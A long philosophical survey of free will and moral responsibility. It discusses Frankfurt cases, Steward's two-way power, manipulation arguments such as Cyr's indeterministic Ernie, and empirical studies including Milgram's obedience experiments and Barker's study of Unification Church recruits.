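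Some compatibilists also reject Frankfurt's argument. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* defends compatibilism but calls his strategy a bad one that should not change the mind of anyone who starts from the common-sense view. Vihvelin's reply, as Turyn explains it, is that Black only threatens to take away Jones's ability to choose differently. Jones keeps all his abilities until Black acts, just as a glass stays fragile until a wizard, who would make it unbreakable the moment anything struck it, casts his spell. This reply is right about Jones's narrow abilities, but he still has no way of voting differently while Black is watching, and that was the alternative most people had in mind.

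John Martin Fischer, who agrees with Frankfurt about Jones, also has to decide what to hold fixed. In *Moral Responsibility and the Metaphysics of Free Will*, a reply to Peter van Inwagen, Fischer (1998) considers a man who is supposed to take medicine upriver to a plague-stricken village. He gets drunk and misses the only boat, which then sinks anyway. He isn't responsible for the villagers' going without the medicine, since they would have gone without it whatever he did. In Fischer's variation, the boat arrives safely, but a hidden intervener would have made the man drink if he had been about to stay sober. He again had no way to get the medicine there, yet Fischer thinks he is responsible. Fischer explains the difference by holding fixed the fact that the intervener did nothing, so that the man would have saved the village if he had caught the boat. Fischer therefore denies that responsibility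 requires alternatives, but he still decides who is responsible partly by asking what would have happened if the person had acted differently.

### A power to act or refrain

Helen Steward accepts that Frankfurt refuted the principle as he stated it. But in *Frankfurt cases, alternative possibilities and agency as a two-way power* (2021), she argues that acting at all involves an alternative, and that Jones had it. When water dissolves salt, we think it had to do so in those circumstances, which makes its power one-way. *Do Animals Have Free Will?*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, gives the example of oxygen and water, which must rust iron once the three are together. Steward thinks we understand a person's power to act as two-way, because the person might not have used it in the same circumstances.

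On this view, Jones voted for Clinton by using a power that he need not have used. If he hadn't used it, Black would have made Jones's brain and body go through the motions of voting. But that would have been Black's doing, and Jones would not have acted. Steward therefore proposes that people are morally responsible only for what they do by exercising a two-way power. She doesn't assume in this argument that determinism is false, and she leaves compatibilists free to seek their own account of the power.

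This doesn't commit Steward to saying that Luther could have recanted. She accepts that a person's motives can make it inconceivable that he would fail to do a certain thing, and even allows that a threat could have this effect on someone who wanted at all costs to avoid the penalty. But she distinguishes the kind of thing a person does from the particular action by which he does it. Her preference for Scotland over the Isle of Wight may determine where she goes on holiday, but not exactly how her hands move on the steering wheel on the way there. Similarly, Luther's conscience may have guaranteed that he would refuse without guaranteeing his particular act of refusing.

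Garnett points out an advantage of this in his discussion of Steward's book *A Metaphysics for Freedom*. Critics often say that libertarians value a freedom to be irrational, since libertarians want people to be able to do things they have every reason not to do. Steward requires only that free people be able to refrain from what they actually do. She thinks this is all Joe needed when he decided to move in with his girlfriend. Having this power is much less of a drawback for him than being able to make a foolish decision would be.

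The power is harder to explain when a person's motives are very specific. Steward allows that someone might find it inconceivable not to act at a precise time and in a precise way. She still thinks that each use of the power is optional, and she denies that she means only the freedom to vary small details. But if Luther's conscience had demanded a specific word at a specific second, it is difficult to see how he could have been able to refrain from saying it and yet unable to do otherwise. Steward admits that the alternative she has in mind is very hard to describe.

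The philosopher Kim Frost has raised a more general problem, which Steward (2020) sets out and tries to solve in *Agency as a Two-Way Power*. We normally identify a power by what it is a power to do. If a single description covers both acting and refraining, the two-way power looks like a one-way power. If they need separate descriptions, it may be just a pair of one-way powers.

### Why libertarians want robust alternatives

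Many philosophers would say Steward has found an alternative for Jones, but one too slight to matter. Fischer calls such small alternatives "flickers of freedom". Suppose Black's cue is an involuntary blush, which appears whenever Jones is about to consider voting for Bush. Jones could then have blushed, and events would have gone differently. But he doesn't control his blushes, and it would be odd if the possibility of blushing made him responsible for his vote.

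Philosophers usually count an alternative as robust only if it was within the person's control and she could have avoided responsibility for what she actually did by freely taking it. As Pereboom puts it, she could have done something "to get herself off the hook". Similarly, David Widerker says that anyone facing blame may ask what he should have done instead. If a man coughs loudly in a lecture because an insect has flown into his mouth, that question has no good answer, and blaming him seems unfair.

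Libertarians have a further reason to want robust alternatives. They reject determinism because they think it would take away people's control over what they do. Plum's small chance of collapsing before the murder gives him no more control over whether he commits it. If libertarians accepted such alternatives, they could not answer the charge that they have merely added luck.

Steward replies that the demand for robustness comes from ideas about fairness, while her requirement comes from asking what makes the vote Jones's action. For the vote to be his action, it is enough that he might not have exercised his power, and he needn't have been able to choose something else. This is a better alternative than a blush, since it concerns the same power that he used in voting. But it leaves the question about fairness open. If Jones had held back, Black would have taken over, and Jones could neither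 have foreseen nor prevented this. Someone who thinks that blame is unfair without a real way out will not be satisfied. Steward is fairly sympathetic to Frankfurt's view that fairness doesn't require alternatives, so she may not mind.

### Four people compared

Four people each do one thing rather than another. A bank teller calmly considers refusing a robber who is pointing a gun at her, then hands over the money. A clerk at the next window also hands over money, because the robber's gang has put a device in his brain that makes him want to and leaves him unable to want anything else. Luther refuses to recant. Ruth turns down a place at nursing college because her parents raised her from infancy to find nursing shameful.

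The table shows in which senses each of them could have done otherwise, assuming that determinism is false, that the teller's past left both answers open to her, and that Luther and Ruth really couldn't bring themselves to do the other thing.

| What "could have done otherwise" means | Teller | Clerk with implant | Luther | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had the general ability and the opportunity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
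| Would have, if they had chosen to | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Possible given the external situation (Knowles) | Yes | No | Yes | Probably |
| Possible given everything, or all-in | Yes | No | No | No |
| Could have refrained from that particular act (Steward) | Yes | Yes, if he acts at all | Yes | Yes |

If having an opportunity requires only suitable surroundings, the top two rows are the same for everyone, so they can't explain why the clerk's situation seems so much worse than Luther's. Knowles can explain the difference because he counts the clerk's desire as external and Luther's conscience as his own. His verdict on Ruth is less certain because it depends on whether her shame is hiding an earlier self or is part of the only self she has had.

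In the all-in sense, Luther is in the same position as the clerk. A libertarian who wants to treat them differently has to look at how each came to be in that position, perhaps by tracing Luther's character to earlier free choices. By the same test, Luther differs from Ruth if she never had such a choice, whereas Knowles may treat the two alike.

In Steward's row, the clerk's answer depends on how the device works. If it only gives him a desire, he may still be the one who opens the drawer, and he need not have opened it at just that moment. If it produces his decision directly, as Black's device would, she would say that he doesn't act. A person can also be able to refrain in her sense while having only one kind of thing to do, as Luther's case shows. Being able to refrain from refusing at that instant doesn't give Luther a robust alternative, because refraining would not have been a way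 of recanting.

None of the rows in the table matches how we ordinarily praise and blame people. The teller could have refused in every sense listed, and refusing was a robust alternative for her, yet we ordinarily excuse her. Luther couldn't have recanted in the all-in sense, but his admirers still give him full credit. This is partly because the teller's alternative was terrible and partly because Luther's refusal came from his beliefs.

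The narrowing argument needs the all-in sense, because only in that sense does having a single option mean that earlier conditions necessitated the act. Of the four, the teller is under the most obvious pressure, yet she is the only one who could have done otherwise in that sense. The clerk, Luther and Ruth couldn't have, but this is an assumption built into the table. In Ruth's case, showing that her upbringing made it impossible to accept the place would take evidence beyond her brother's description of it.

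## Controlling someone's options without determining the choice

Suppose Ruth's brother is wrong, and she could have accepted the nursing place even given her whole past. Her parents may still have controlled her. They chose her school, vetted her friends and supplied most of what she knew about hospitals, and she did what they had hoped. If someone can control a person who still has real alternatives, necessitation can't be the only thing wrong with control.

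Professor Plum's small chance of collapsing before the murder is a poor test of this, because he could not choose to collapse. A better test would involve a victim who could have decided differently but whose decision still seems to be someone else's. The philosophers who have tried to describe such a case mostly wanted to show that manipulation is as much a problem for libertarians as for compatibilists.

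### The painter who became a hacker

Cyr quotes at length a case that Ishtiyaque Haji and Stefaan Cuypers published in 2001. Jenny is a skilled painter who loves good food. Max, an eccentric neurologist, kidnaps her to try out a new kind of brain surgery. He anaesthetises her and turns her into the psychological twin of Jim, a successful computer hacker. She wakes with new values and goals and no idea that anyone has interfered with her. When the morning news mentions a new computer system at a bank in Brussels, she moves a large sum from the bank into her own account.

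Jenny resembles Sally, who woke up with a murderer's values. But Haji and Cuypers want Jenny to meet libertarian conditions for freedom, so nothing can have determined that she would rob the bank. They think she isn't responsible for the theft, and that libertarians therefore have the same problem as compatibilists.

The case doesn't work against libertarians who care about a person's history. Kane can excuse Jenny because she had no part in forming her new character. Mele once proposed conditions for libertarians that exclude anyone whose motives came from this sort of tampering. Haji and Cuypers answered that compatibilists could also add a condition about history, which would leave neither side with an advantage. Cyr thinks they are mistaken, because such a condition lets a compatibilist excuse Jenny but not the Ernie of the original zygote argument, who had no earlier values for anyone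 to overwrite.

### The shopper and the eggs

In Roger Clarke's *How to Manipulate an Incompatibilistically Free Agent* (2012), the victim keeps her own values. A mad scientist called Brown wants a shopper to buy eggs from battery-caged hens instead of organic eggs, which cost a little more. She makes up her own mind, and nothing determines what she will choose. If she picks the organic eggs, Brown erases her memory of the choice and makes her choose again. He repeats this until she picks the battery eggs, which Clarke says she is bound to do eventually. Clarke thinks that she meets the libertarian conditions for freedom when she does, but that she isn't responsible, because Brown manipulated her into it.

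Suppose she has a 10% chance of picking the battery eggs each time. Over 44 rounds, she has about a 99% chance of picking them at least once. But if she reaches the forty-fourth round, she is still 90% likely to pick the organic eggs, as she was in the first. Brown has made an outcome almost certain without making any particular choice more likely. Ruth's parents could try something similar by asking her every Sunday to join the firm, until she agreed, although Ruth would remember the earlier requests and they might wear her down.

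Cyr denies that Brown manipulates the shopper. Brown removes a few memories, but he does not influence what she values or wants, and buying the organic eggs is a robust alternative for her every time. She might pick the battery eggs in the first round, before Brown has done anything to her, and it would then be very strange to excuse her. If she picks them in the second round, Cyr suggests, we may hesitate to blame her only because she also deserves some credit for choosing the organic eggs in the first.

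This seems right. Brown has real power over which of the woman's choices counts, but that doesn't make the choice any less hers. Cyr thinks any remaining worry about the case is about luck. With the same reasons, the woman chooses one way in one round and the other way in the next, as Alice did when God replayed the universe.

### A goddess whose plan could fail

Cyr built his case on one from *Aborting the zygote argument* (Kearns, 2011). Kearns moved the story to an indeterministic universe to separate Diana's manipulation from determinism. Because of the way Diana made him, Ernie might become incapacitated at any moment in this universe, but he never does, and his life goes as she planned.

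Kearns used this Ernie to defend compatibilism. Mele could compare the original Ernie with ordinary people in a deterministic world because the past and the laws of nature settle what all of them do. The past and the laws don't settle what the new Ernie does, so even someone who excuses him needs a further reason to excuse ordinary people whose acts are determined.

Kearns's Ernie has the same limitation as Plum, because becoming incapacitated is something that would happen to him. Cyr's 2020 version gives Ernie real choices. Diana knows the laws of her indeterministic universe and a great deal about human genetics, and she plans a whole life for Ernie that leads to one act when he is thirty. Cyr doesn't say what the act is, but the case is easier to judge if we suppose it is the murder of a business rival. Diana designs the zygote so that Ernie will have the beliefs, desires and values she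 wants before he makes any morally significant decision. These attitudes make it more likely that his life will follow the plan, but they don't guarantee it.

Diana also arranges Ernie's circumstances, an idea Cyr took from *The Truman Show*, a film about a man who doesn't know that his whole life is a television programme. If Ernie had gone to a certain party, he would have met the love of his life, and the act at thirty would have become unthinkable for him, so Diana makes him ill just before the party starts. She will obliterate him immediately if he ever departs from her plan, but he never does. At thirty he does what she wanted, for reasons of his own, and nothing determined that he would.

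Cyr then offers an argument with a gap in it, which any particular libertarian theory can fill:

1. Intuitively, Ernie is neither free nor responsible when he does what Diana planned for him at thirty.
2. According to [libertarian theory], he is both free and responsible.
3. Therefore, [libertarian theory] is false.

The conclusion follows only if the intuition in the first line is correct. The argument is also aimed at one theory at a time, whereas the original manipulation argument is aimed at compatibilism as a whole. The argument about Ernie can't be extended to ordinary people, because most people in an indeterministic world have no Diana, and the mere fact that nothing determined their acts is no reason to excuse them. The philosopher Matt King had used a more general parallel argument to defend compatibilism, which Cyr criticised partly for this reason in an earlier paper, *The Parallel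 Manipulation Argument*.

### Testing Ernie against three libertarian theories

Libertarian theories differ mainly over what causes a free decision, and Cyr tests Ernie against one theory of each main type.

Kane thinks that mental events, such as having a reason, cause free decisions without determining them. He also requires self-forming actions, and Diana's plan includes several. At various points in his life, Ernie has to choose between what morality requires and what he thinks is best for himself, and he could choose either. These choices shape the character from which he later acts. Kane later also required that a torn person control both of her competing efforts, but only in the way compatibilists describe, and Ernie has that kind of control.

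On O'Connor's theory, a person causes a decision by directly bringing about an intention to act. A reason can't also cause that intention, so O'Connor explains acting for a reason by making the reason part of what the person intends. For example, a woman might intend to ring her sister in order to cheer her up. Ernie brings about his own intentions throughout his life, including the one at thirty, which includes a reason in the same way.

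Carl Ginet thinks that a free act starts with a decision that nothing causes. The decision has an "actish phenomenal quality", which means roughly that the person feels as if she is directly making it happen. A manipulated person can still make such a decision freely on Ginet's view, because he requires little more than that the person is rational, that nothing determined the decision and that no irresistible compulsion was at work. Ernie meets these conditions too, because Diana influences what he is like and what situation he is in but does not interfere with the decision itself.

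Cyr stipulates some of this by writing the theories' requirements into his story. That is fair, because Mele and Pereboom did the same with compatibilist requirements when they described Ernie and Plum.

Cyr concludes that manipulation arguments separate sceptics about freedom and responsibility from those who believe in them, rather than compatibilists from incompatibilists. If manipulation is a problem, it is a problem for every view on which people are free. He accepts that a problem shared by all these views is still a problem, and he leaves open whether the sceptics are right.

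In the University of Delaware thesis *Free Will, Manipulation Arguments, and Sourcehood*, Szczechowski (2021) discusses Cyr's argument and takes the sceptical side. Szczechowski suggests that a manipulated person's causal history may itself make him not responsible. Since everyone has a causal history, manipulation arguments could then support impossibilism, the view that nobody can have free will whether or not determinism is true. A libertarian would object that it matters whether the history contains real choices.

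### How much Diana controls

One objection to Cyr is that Ernie's alternatives aren't robust. If Ernie departs from the plan, Diana destroys him, and his destruction seems to be another thing that might merely happen to him. Cyr answers that Ernie would have to depart from the plan first, and that doing so is within his control. If he decided to spare his rival and vanished a moment later, he would still have made that decision, and nobody could blame him for a murder. Frankfurt's Black, by contrast, would have stepped in before Jones could make a decision Black didn't want.

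This is a good answer, but it makes Diana's readiness to destroy Ernie seem less important. Ernie doesn't know about her readiness, so it can't frighten him into anything, and she never acts on it. If Frankfurt is right that an excuse has to explain why the person acted, her readiness gives Ernie no excuse. It guarantees only that by thirty he will either have done what Diana wanted or be dead. If anything in the story takes away his responsibility, it must be the way she designed and steered him.

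How much control these give her depends on the odds. Suppose the plan includes twenty choices in which Ernie is torn, and each has a 90% chance of going her way if the earlier ones have. The plan then has about a 12% chance of succeeding. With even odds each time, it would have less than a one in a million chance. Diana could keep making new Ernies and destroying the failures until one did everything she wanted, but she would be searching for a murderer more than controlling one. Brown does much the same when he waits for the shopper to pick the right eggs.

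To be reasonably confident that her plan will succeed, Diana needs each choice to be nearly certain. At 99% each, the plan has about an 82% chance of success. But raising the odds this far makes it harder to believe that Ernie was torn, as Kane's theory requires. Todd argued that if Diana had left a choice to Ernie, she ought to be nervous about it. Cyr's Diana has good reason to be nervous, which suggests that she has given up some of her control.

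Cyr thinks Ernie is at Diana's mercy even if her plan is unlikely to succeed, as long as she would obliterate him for departing from it. His life certainly is at her mercy, but it is less clear that his decisions are. If a hidden sniper is watching a man in a café, the man is at the sniper's mercy, but he can choose his lunch as freely as anyone else there.

### Whether Ernie is responsible after all

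Cyr doesn't feel that Ernie is unfree or blameless in either universe, but he asks why anyone who excuses Ernie in the deterministic universe should blame him in the indeterministic one. The obvious answer is that Ernie could have done otherwise only in the indeterministic universe, but Cyr replies that this answer abandons the manipulation argument. If the trouble is that Ernie lacked alternatives, compatibilists face only the familiar worry about determinism and the freedom to do otherwise, and the story about Diana adds no new problem. Cyr also suspects that the original story disturbs people because someone secretly uses Ernie for her own ends, which Diana does in both universes.

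A libertarian could accept Cyr's first point with little difficulty. A story can draw attention to an old problem without adding a new one, and Todd uses Diana's calm in this way. But a libertarian who gives this reply can no longer say that the manipulation is what makes Ernie unfree.

Cyr later became more cautious about his own case. In their survey, De Marco and Cyr say it is difficult to describe someone designed from the start who meets the usual libertarian conditions but intuitively lacks responsibility. Cyr's Ernie is the only detailed attempt they know of. They think that if nobody can improve on it, manipulation cases may challenge libertarians and compatibilists equally only when the manipulator alters someone partway through life.

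Their example of such a person, adapted from one of Mele's, is Paru. She is as kind as Sally was but dislikes her twin neighbours, Peter and Pecker. Manipulators change her values overnight, much as the psychologists changed Sally's. The next day she considers murder. Given the entire past and the laws of nature, three things could happen. She could choose to kill Peter, choose to kill Pecker or lose consciousness. She chooses to kill Peter.

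Paru's manipulators controlled her options without determining which one she chose. She could have chosen not to kill Peter, but her only alternative was to murder someone else. If we excuse her, it can't be because earlier conditions necessitated her killing Peter.

Kane can excuse Paru for being a killer, because she had no part in forming the values that left her with only murders to choose from. He might have to say that she is responsible for killing Peter rather than Pecker, which is an odd thing to be responsible for. A libertarian who looks only at the moment of choice has more difficulty excusing her, and would probably have to require that at least one alternative be morally better than what the person does. King has described a variation that includes a good alternative, and it is much less obvious that we should completely excuse someone who could have chosen it.

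### Defences of libertarian theories

G. K. Harrison, in *Modest libertarianism and clandestine control* (2008), argues that hidden manipulation doesn't threaten theories like O'Connor's. He adds that compatibilists can't point to a relevant difference between these theories and more modest libertarian ones, so they have to treat both as safe. Cyr's case of Ernie casts doubt on the first claim. Diana doesn't need to cause Ernie's intentions if she can arrange which reasons he will have and keep him away from anything that might change his mind.

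John Lemos has given the most detailed defense of Kane. In a 2018 book he answers Haji and Cuypers, Clarke, and Pereboom, who raises a similar challenge. He argues that the features of Kane's theory that protect it from manipulation objections also help explain why compatibilism remains vulnerable to them. Jenny's case shows how this might work, since Kane can excuse her but a compatibilist who asks only how her desires fit together now cannot.

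McCormick (2018), reviewing Lemos's *A Pragmatic Approach to Libertarian Free Will* under the same title, praises his account of Kane but finds his case against compatibilism weak. Some compatibilists say that even an "instant agent", who springs into existence fully formed, could be responsible for what she does. Lemos answers that this "just seems wrongheaded". McCormick objects that this begs the question, because these compatibilists already know how their view sounds and have accepted it. The objection is fair, but it affects only Lemos's attack on compatibilism. Kane's theory could survive the manipulation cases even if compatibilism did too.

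In 2022 Lemos defended Kane again, this time against Dwayne Moore. Moore had argued that if which of a person's efforts succeeds depends on undetermined events in her brain, the result is luck and she doesn't control it. Lemos replied that the person needs only the control over her efforts that compatibilists describe. Nobody is threatening her or operating her brain from outside, she responds to reasons, and she wants to act on the desires behind her efforts. In *Lemos on the Physical Indeterminism Luck Objection*, Moore finds this reply surprising from a libertarian, since people often become libertarians because they think such control is not enough.

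Moore points out that Plum has this control too. In B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two*, planners condition the citizens of a community to want the lives they lead. Kane himself complained that although these citizens do whatever they want, their wills are not their own, because the planners gave them their purposes.

The comparison is inexact because Kane's businesswoman is making two efforts and could succeed at either, while Plum and the citizens of Walden Two have no such choice. Lemos can say that control over each effort makes her free only if she could succeed at either one. But a manipulator like Diana could give Ernie both his ambition and his conscience, arrange for them to clash and leave the outcome open. She wouldn't be threatening him or operating his brain while he chose, so she wouldn't violate any of Lemos's conditions.

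A defender of Kane should probably accept that Ernie is responsible, at least if his choices between ambition and conscience really could have gone either way. The defender must then reject the first line of Cyr's argument, but need not approve of what Diana did. On Garnett's account, Ernie is subject to Diana's will because he would reject her plan for him if he knew of it. She has wronged him by secretly arranging his life for her own purposes, whether or not he deserves blame for the murder. Ruth could have a similar complaint against her parents even if she freely turned nursing down.

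## Experiments on pressure, manipulation and judgments of freedom

Much of the argument about manipulation depends on how readers react to invented people such as Plum and Ernie. Philosophers and psychologists have tested these reactions by giving similar stories to people with no theory to defend. Their experiments are evidence about what people think freedom and blame require, but they can't establish whether earlier conditions necessitated anyone's act, because people could agree about a case and still be wrong about what caused it. To find out how far pressure controls behaviour, researchers have to watch people under pressure, as Stanley Milgram and Eileen Barker did.

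### Wanting to do what the hijackers demand

Woolfolk, Doris and Darley (2005), in *Identification, situational constraint, and social cognition*, gave 72 students one of four versions of a story about Bill, who discovers on holiday that his wife is having an affair with his friend Frank. Hijackers seize their plane home, hand Bill a pistol with one bullet and order him to shoot Frank, which he does in every version.

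In the versions with a strong threat, eight hijackers say they will kill Bill, Frank and ten other passengers if Bill refuses. In the versions with a weaker threat, there are only three hijackers, troops have surrounded the plane, and Bill can see a risky way to resist. The story also varies what Bill wants. Either he had already decided to kill Frank and welcomes the chance, or he had forgiven Frank and is horrified.

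A second experiment, with 48 students, added a "compliance drug" that makes Bill unable to disobey. He watches his own hand raise the pistol and feels like a puppet. In a third experiment, another 48 students read versions that left out whether Bill wanted to kill Frank, and rated how free Bill was to do something else. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher numbers mean more freedom or responsibility.

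| | Weaker threat | Strong threat | Drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to do otherwise | 5.21 | 3.08 | 1.98 |
| Responsible, if he wanted to kill Frank | 5.49 | 4.81 | 3.25 |
| Responsible, if he did not | 4.38 | 3.11 | 2.25 |

Participants judged Bill more responsible when he wanted to kill Frank, at every level of pressure. The published statistics imply that, in the first experiment, his wish explained about 9% of the variation in responsibility ratings not explained by the level of pressure, and in the second about 19%. Woolfolk and colleagues suggest that ordinary people may sometimes judge as compatibilists do, particularly Frankfurt, who connects responsibility with endorsing one's actions.

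However, the drugged Bill is a poor test of Frankfurt's view because his wish plays no part in what his arm does. Frankfurt excused the terrified Jones for a similar reason. The students may have blamed Bill for wanting a murder, a possibility Woolfolk and colleagues raise themselves. Bill's rating of 3.25 is below the midpoint of the scale, and only about eight students read each version in that experiment.

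The freedom ratings may be more useful. Under the strong threat, Bill could have refused and faced terrible consequences, but students rated his freedom to do otherwise at only 3.08. They seem to have counted an unacceptable alternative as hardly an alternative at all, as people often do when they say "I had no choice".

### Why people excuse an indoctrinated murderer

In *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, Sripada (2011) used a story based partly on Professor Plum. Dr Z, an expert in indoctrination, hates Mrs White and plans to raise an orphan who will kill her. He will reward the right behaviour and script all the major events in the child's life. He has already tried this with five other children, and each grew up to kill the person Dr Z had chosen.

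Half of the 240 participants read that Dr Z carried out his plan on a boy called Bill, who never found out. The other half read that another family adopted Bill at the last minute, and that he came to hate Mrs White by chance. In both versions, the adult Bill thinks clearly about his values, kills her and wholeheartedly endorses what he has done.

Among those who read that Bill grew up with the other family, 91% agreed that he killed Mrs White of his own free will, compared with 36% of those who read that Dr Z had raised him. The average ratings differed by about 1.6 standard deviations, a very large effect for a psychology experiment. But people were more willing to say that the indoctrinated Bill was morally responsible than that he acted freely. On a scale from 1 (strong agreement) to 7 (strong disagreement), his average was 3.16 for moral responsibility and 4.09 for free will, so on the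 whole they still held him responsible. This resembles the verdict on Ernie that Garnett recommends to compatibilists.

Sripada wanted to know why people denied that Bill was free. Incompatibilists would expect the reason to be that Bill's values came from a source outside his control, while many compatibilists would expect it to be an assumption that the indoctrination had damaged his mind. The participants therefore also rated two kinds of damage: bad information, such as lies about Mrs White or ignorance of right and wrong, and a conflict between the killing and the person Bill was "deep down inside".

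People who thought that Bill had suffered such damage tended to think he was less free. Sripada estimated that these beliefs could explain about 82% of the difference between the two groups' judgments of freedom. The remaining difference was not statistically significant.

Another 120 people read the indoctrination story with an extra paragraph in which Bill had learned about morality, knew the truth about Mrs White and was not acting on an irresistible impulse. This time 66% agreed that he acted of his own free will. Sripada concludes that manipulation bothers people mainly because they think it impairs the victim, so their reactions give incompatibilists little support.

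In *Outsourcing the deep self*, Björnsson criticized the questions because two of the three statements about Bill's deeper self also mentioned Dr Z. One was that Bill killed "only because Dr. Z wanted him to". Someone could agree with that because they thought the cause of the killing was outside Bill's control, which is the incompatibilist's complaint.

Björnsson repeated the experiment without these references and analysed the answers of 301 people. Beliefs about bad information and the deeper self now left 43% of the effect unexplained. He also compared accounts of which judgments influenced which. In the accounts that fitted best, people first decided that Bill was less free or less responsible, and then concluded that the killing did not reflect who he really was. In the best-fitting one, about half of the effect on responsibility passed through people's agreement that factors outside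 Bill's control ultimately explained the killing.

This is a serious objection to Sripada's conclusion, though it doesn't establish the opposite one. Participants answered all the questions in one sitting, so the order in which they formed their judgments has to be inferred from patterns in their answers. A compatibilist can also agree that factors outside Bill's control explain the killing, if that means Dr Z interfered with how Bill learned to think.

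Björnsson also points out that the story leaves open whether Dr Z's training made the killing certain. If each child had a one in ten chance of turning out differently, Dr Z would still succeed with five in a row 59% of the time. The participants were judging a very effective upbringing, and some may not have thought it necessitated anything.

### Changing a person's mind or his surroundings

Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, tried to find out which part of manipulation people object to. They ran seven experiments, each with 480 people. In one story, a tourist on top of a Manhattan skyscraper drops a pill into a businessman's coffee as part of a plan to kill a man called Cedric. The drug makes the businessman desperately want to kill someone, and he deliberately knocks over his table, which sends Cedric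 backwards onto his head. In the comparison story, a pigeon drops a nut into the coffee. The businessman would rather kill someone than let the coffee scald him, so he does the same thing.

Across all the stories, the average rating for the killer's free will was 2.64 out of 7 when someone had manipulated him and 5.62 when the cause was something like the pigeon. The next experiments added the features of manipulation one at a time. It made no significant difference whether the first cause was a human being, whether that person acted on purpose, or whether he foresaw how the second person would react. When the first person intended the second person's reaction, the second person's responsibility rating fell slightly, from 4.93 to 4.53.

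The effect was much larger in the last experiment. The tourist now planned Cedric's death in both versions. In one he used the drug, and in the other he dropped a nut, knowing that the businessman would kill to avoid the hot coffee. Free will ratings for killers who had meant to kill were 2.78 in the versions with a drug or something similar and 5.23 in the others. Other factors aside, the choice of method explained about 13% of the variation in responsibility ratings, while whether the reaction was intended explained 2%.

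So people's answers depended mainly on whether the tourist had bypassed the businessman's judgment, and much less on whether someone had planned what he would do. Murray and Lombrozo use this against the manipulation argument, since determinism need not bypass anyone's judgment.

This is good evidence that people distinguish controlling someone's situation from controlling his desires, but it is weaker as an objection to Pereboom. A drug that makes a man "desperately" want to kill may seem to give him an irresistible desire, whereas the nut leaves the businessman with his own appalling priorities. Pereboom deliberately gave Plum no irresistible desire. None of the stories includes anyone like Ernie, whose whole character was part of the plan.

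Adam Feltz has tested versions of Pereboom's four cases. Murray and Lombrozo report that the average rating for freedom and responsibility fell below the midpoint only when someone had directly implanted the desires. Björnsson puts the averages at 4.28 when the manipulators had programmed the man in advance and 4.91 when his culture had trained him. So most people don't seem to share Pereboom's verdict on the upbringing case when they read it without his argument. He could answer that the argument is supposed to change their minds.

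Feltz also found that a brain tumour reduced the ratings significantly less than a deliberate manipulator did. This result is hard to reconcile with Pereboom's claim about the machine with no designer.

### Milgram's obedience experiments

In 1961 and 1962, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers at Yale University they were helping with memory research. Each volunteer played a teacher, who had to give a learner an electric shock for every wrong answer and increase the voltage each time. If the teacher hesitated, an experimenter told him to continue. The learner and the experimenter were actors and the shock machine was a prop, according to The Conversation's *Revisiting Milgram's shocking obedience experiments*.

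In the standard version, the teacher could hear the learner crying out in the next room, and 25 of 40 volunteers went to the maximum of 450 volts. Psychiatrists who read the plan had predicted a rate about 500 times lower. Milgram ran 23 versions, and *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combines the results of the 21 in which obeying meant going to the maximum. The table gives the results of the main versions.

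| Version | Reached 450 volts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else presses the switch | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |
| Learner does not cry out | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| All the teachers are women | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| Standard version | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| Shabby office instead of Yale | 19 of 40 | 47.5% |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Teacher holds learner's hand to the plate | 12 of 40 | 30% |
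| Experimenter leaves the room | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| Two fellow teachers refuse | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| Teacher chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |

Across all 21 versions, 323 of 740 people (43.6%) obeyed, so the famous claim that most people will obey holds for only some versions. Milgram's book covered only 18 of them, and Haslam and colleagues found that ten psychology textbooks all left out the same nine, including the one with friends and relatives.

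They also estimated the effect of each feature while controlling for the others. Firm instructions increased obedience. Closeness to the learner, conflicting instructions, the experimenter's absence and seeing others refuse all reduced it. The prestige of Yale and the sex of the teacher made no clear difference.

Other researchers have questioned whether "obedience" is the right word. Dominic Packer reanalysed eight versions of the experiment and found that participants who refused were most likely to do so at 150 volts, when the learner first asked to be let out. This suggests that they were responding to what he said rather than simply reaching the limit of what they could stand. Alex Haslam, who was not involved in *Meta-Milgram*, argues in a news report from the University of Queensland (2014) that those who went on "make active choices" too, because they believe they are contributing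 to something worthwhile. Archival research has also uncovered troubling differences between what Milgram published and how his team ran the sessions, which is reason for some caution about the exact percentages.

In the standard version, fifteen people heard the experimenter's instructions and stopped, so the instructions alone did not necessitate obedience. But this doesn't show that the other twenty-five could have stopped. Perhaps everyone in the population Milgram drew on had a 62.5% chance of obeying, or perhaps 62.5% of them were bound to obey and the rest were bound to refuse. A random sample of forty would produce each possible result with the same probability in either case. Testing the same person twice wouldn't establish which was true, because they would remember the first test during the second.

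Assuming the volunteers in each version were broadly alike, the comparison shows that many who obeyed in the standard version would have refused if two fellow teachers had refused first. They had the general ability to refuse and would have used it in slightly different circumstances. This leaves open whether refusal was an all-in possibility for them.

In one version not included in the table, the experimenter told the teacher to stop while the learner urged him to continue, and all 20 teachers stopped. The teachers presumably did not want to keep giving shocks, and the experimenter gave them a reason to stop, so their unanimous obedience does not show that he forced them.

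*Situationism and Agency* argues that learning how situations influence behaviour can help people resist the harmful effects. For example, a volunteer who had read about Milgram's experiments might well walk out of one, but this would not show that someone who had never heard of them could have done so.

### Recruits to the Unification Church

Milgram's sessions were short, but critics of new religious movements in the 1970s worried about pressure applied over a longer period. They accused the Unification Church, whose members people called Moonies, of brainwashing young adults at residential workshops. The sociologist Eileen Barker studied the Church for several years and published her findings in *The Making of a Moonie* (1984).

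Barker followed up about 1,000 people who had attended Unification Church workshops in the London area in 1979. About 90% had no further involvement. About 8% joined for more than a week, and fewer than 4% were still members two years later. If the Church had a technique that no one could resist, it would have kept far more of them.

A defender of the brainwashing theory could say that the technique works only on certain people, and that those people could not resist it. Barker's percentages can't refute this, for the same reason that Milgram's can't. But the defender then has to say what was special about the recruits, which makes their own character and circumstances part of the explanation. The defender also needs evidence that the influence was irresistible besides the fact that the recruits joined, since people join religions for reasons of their own.

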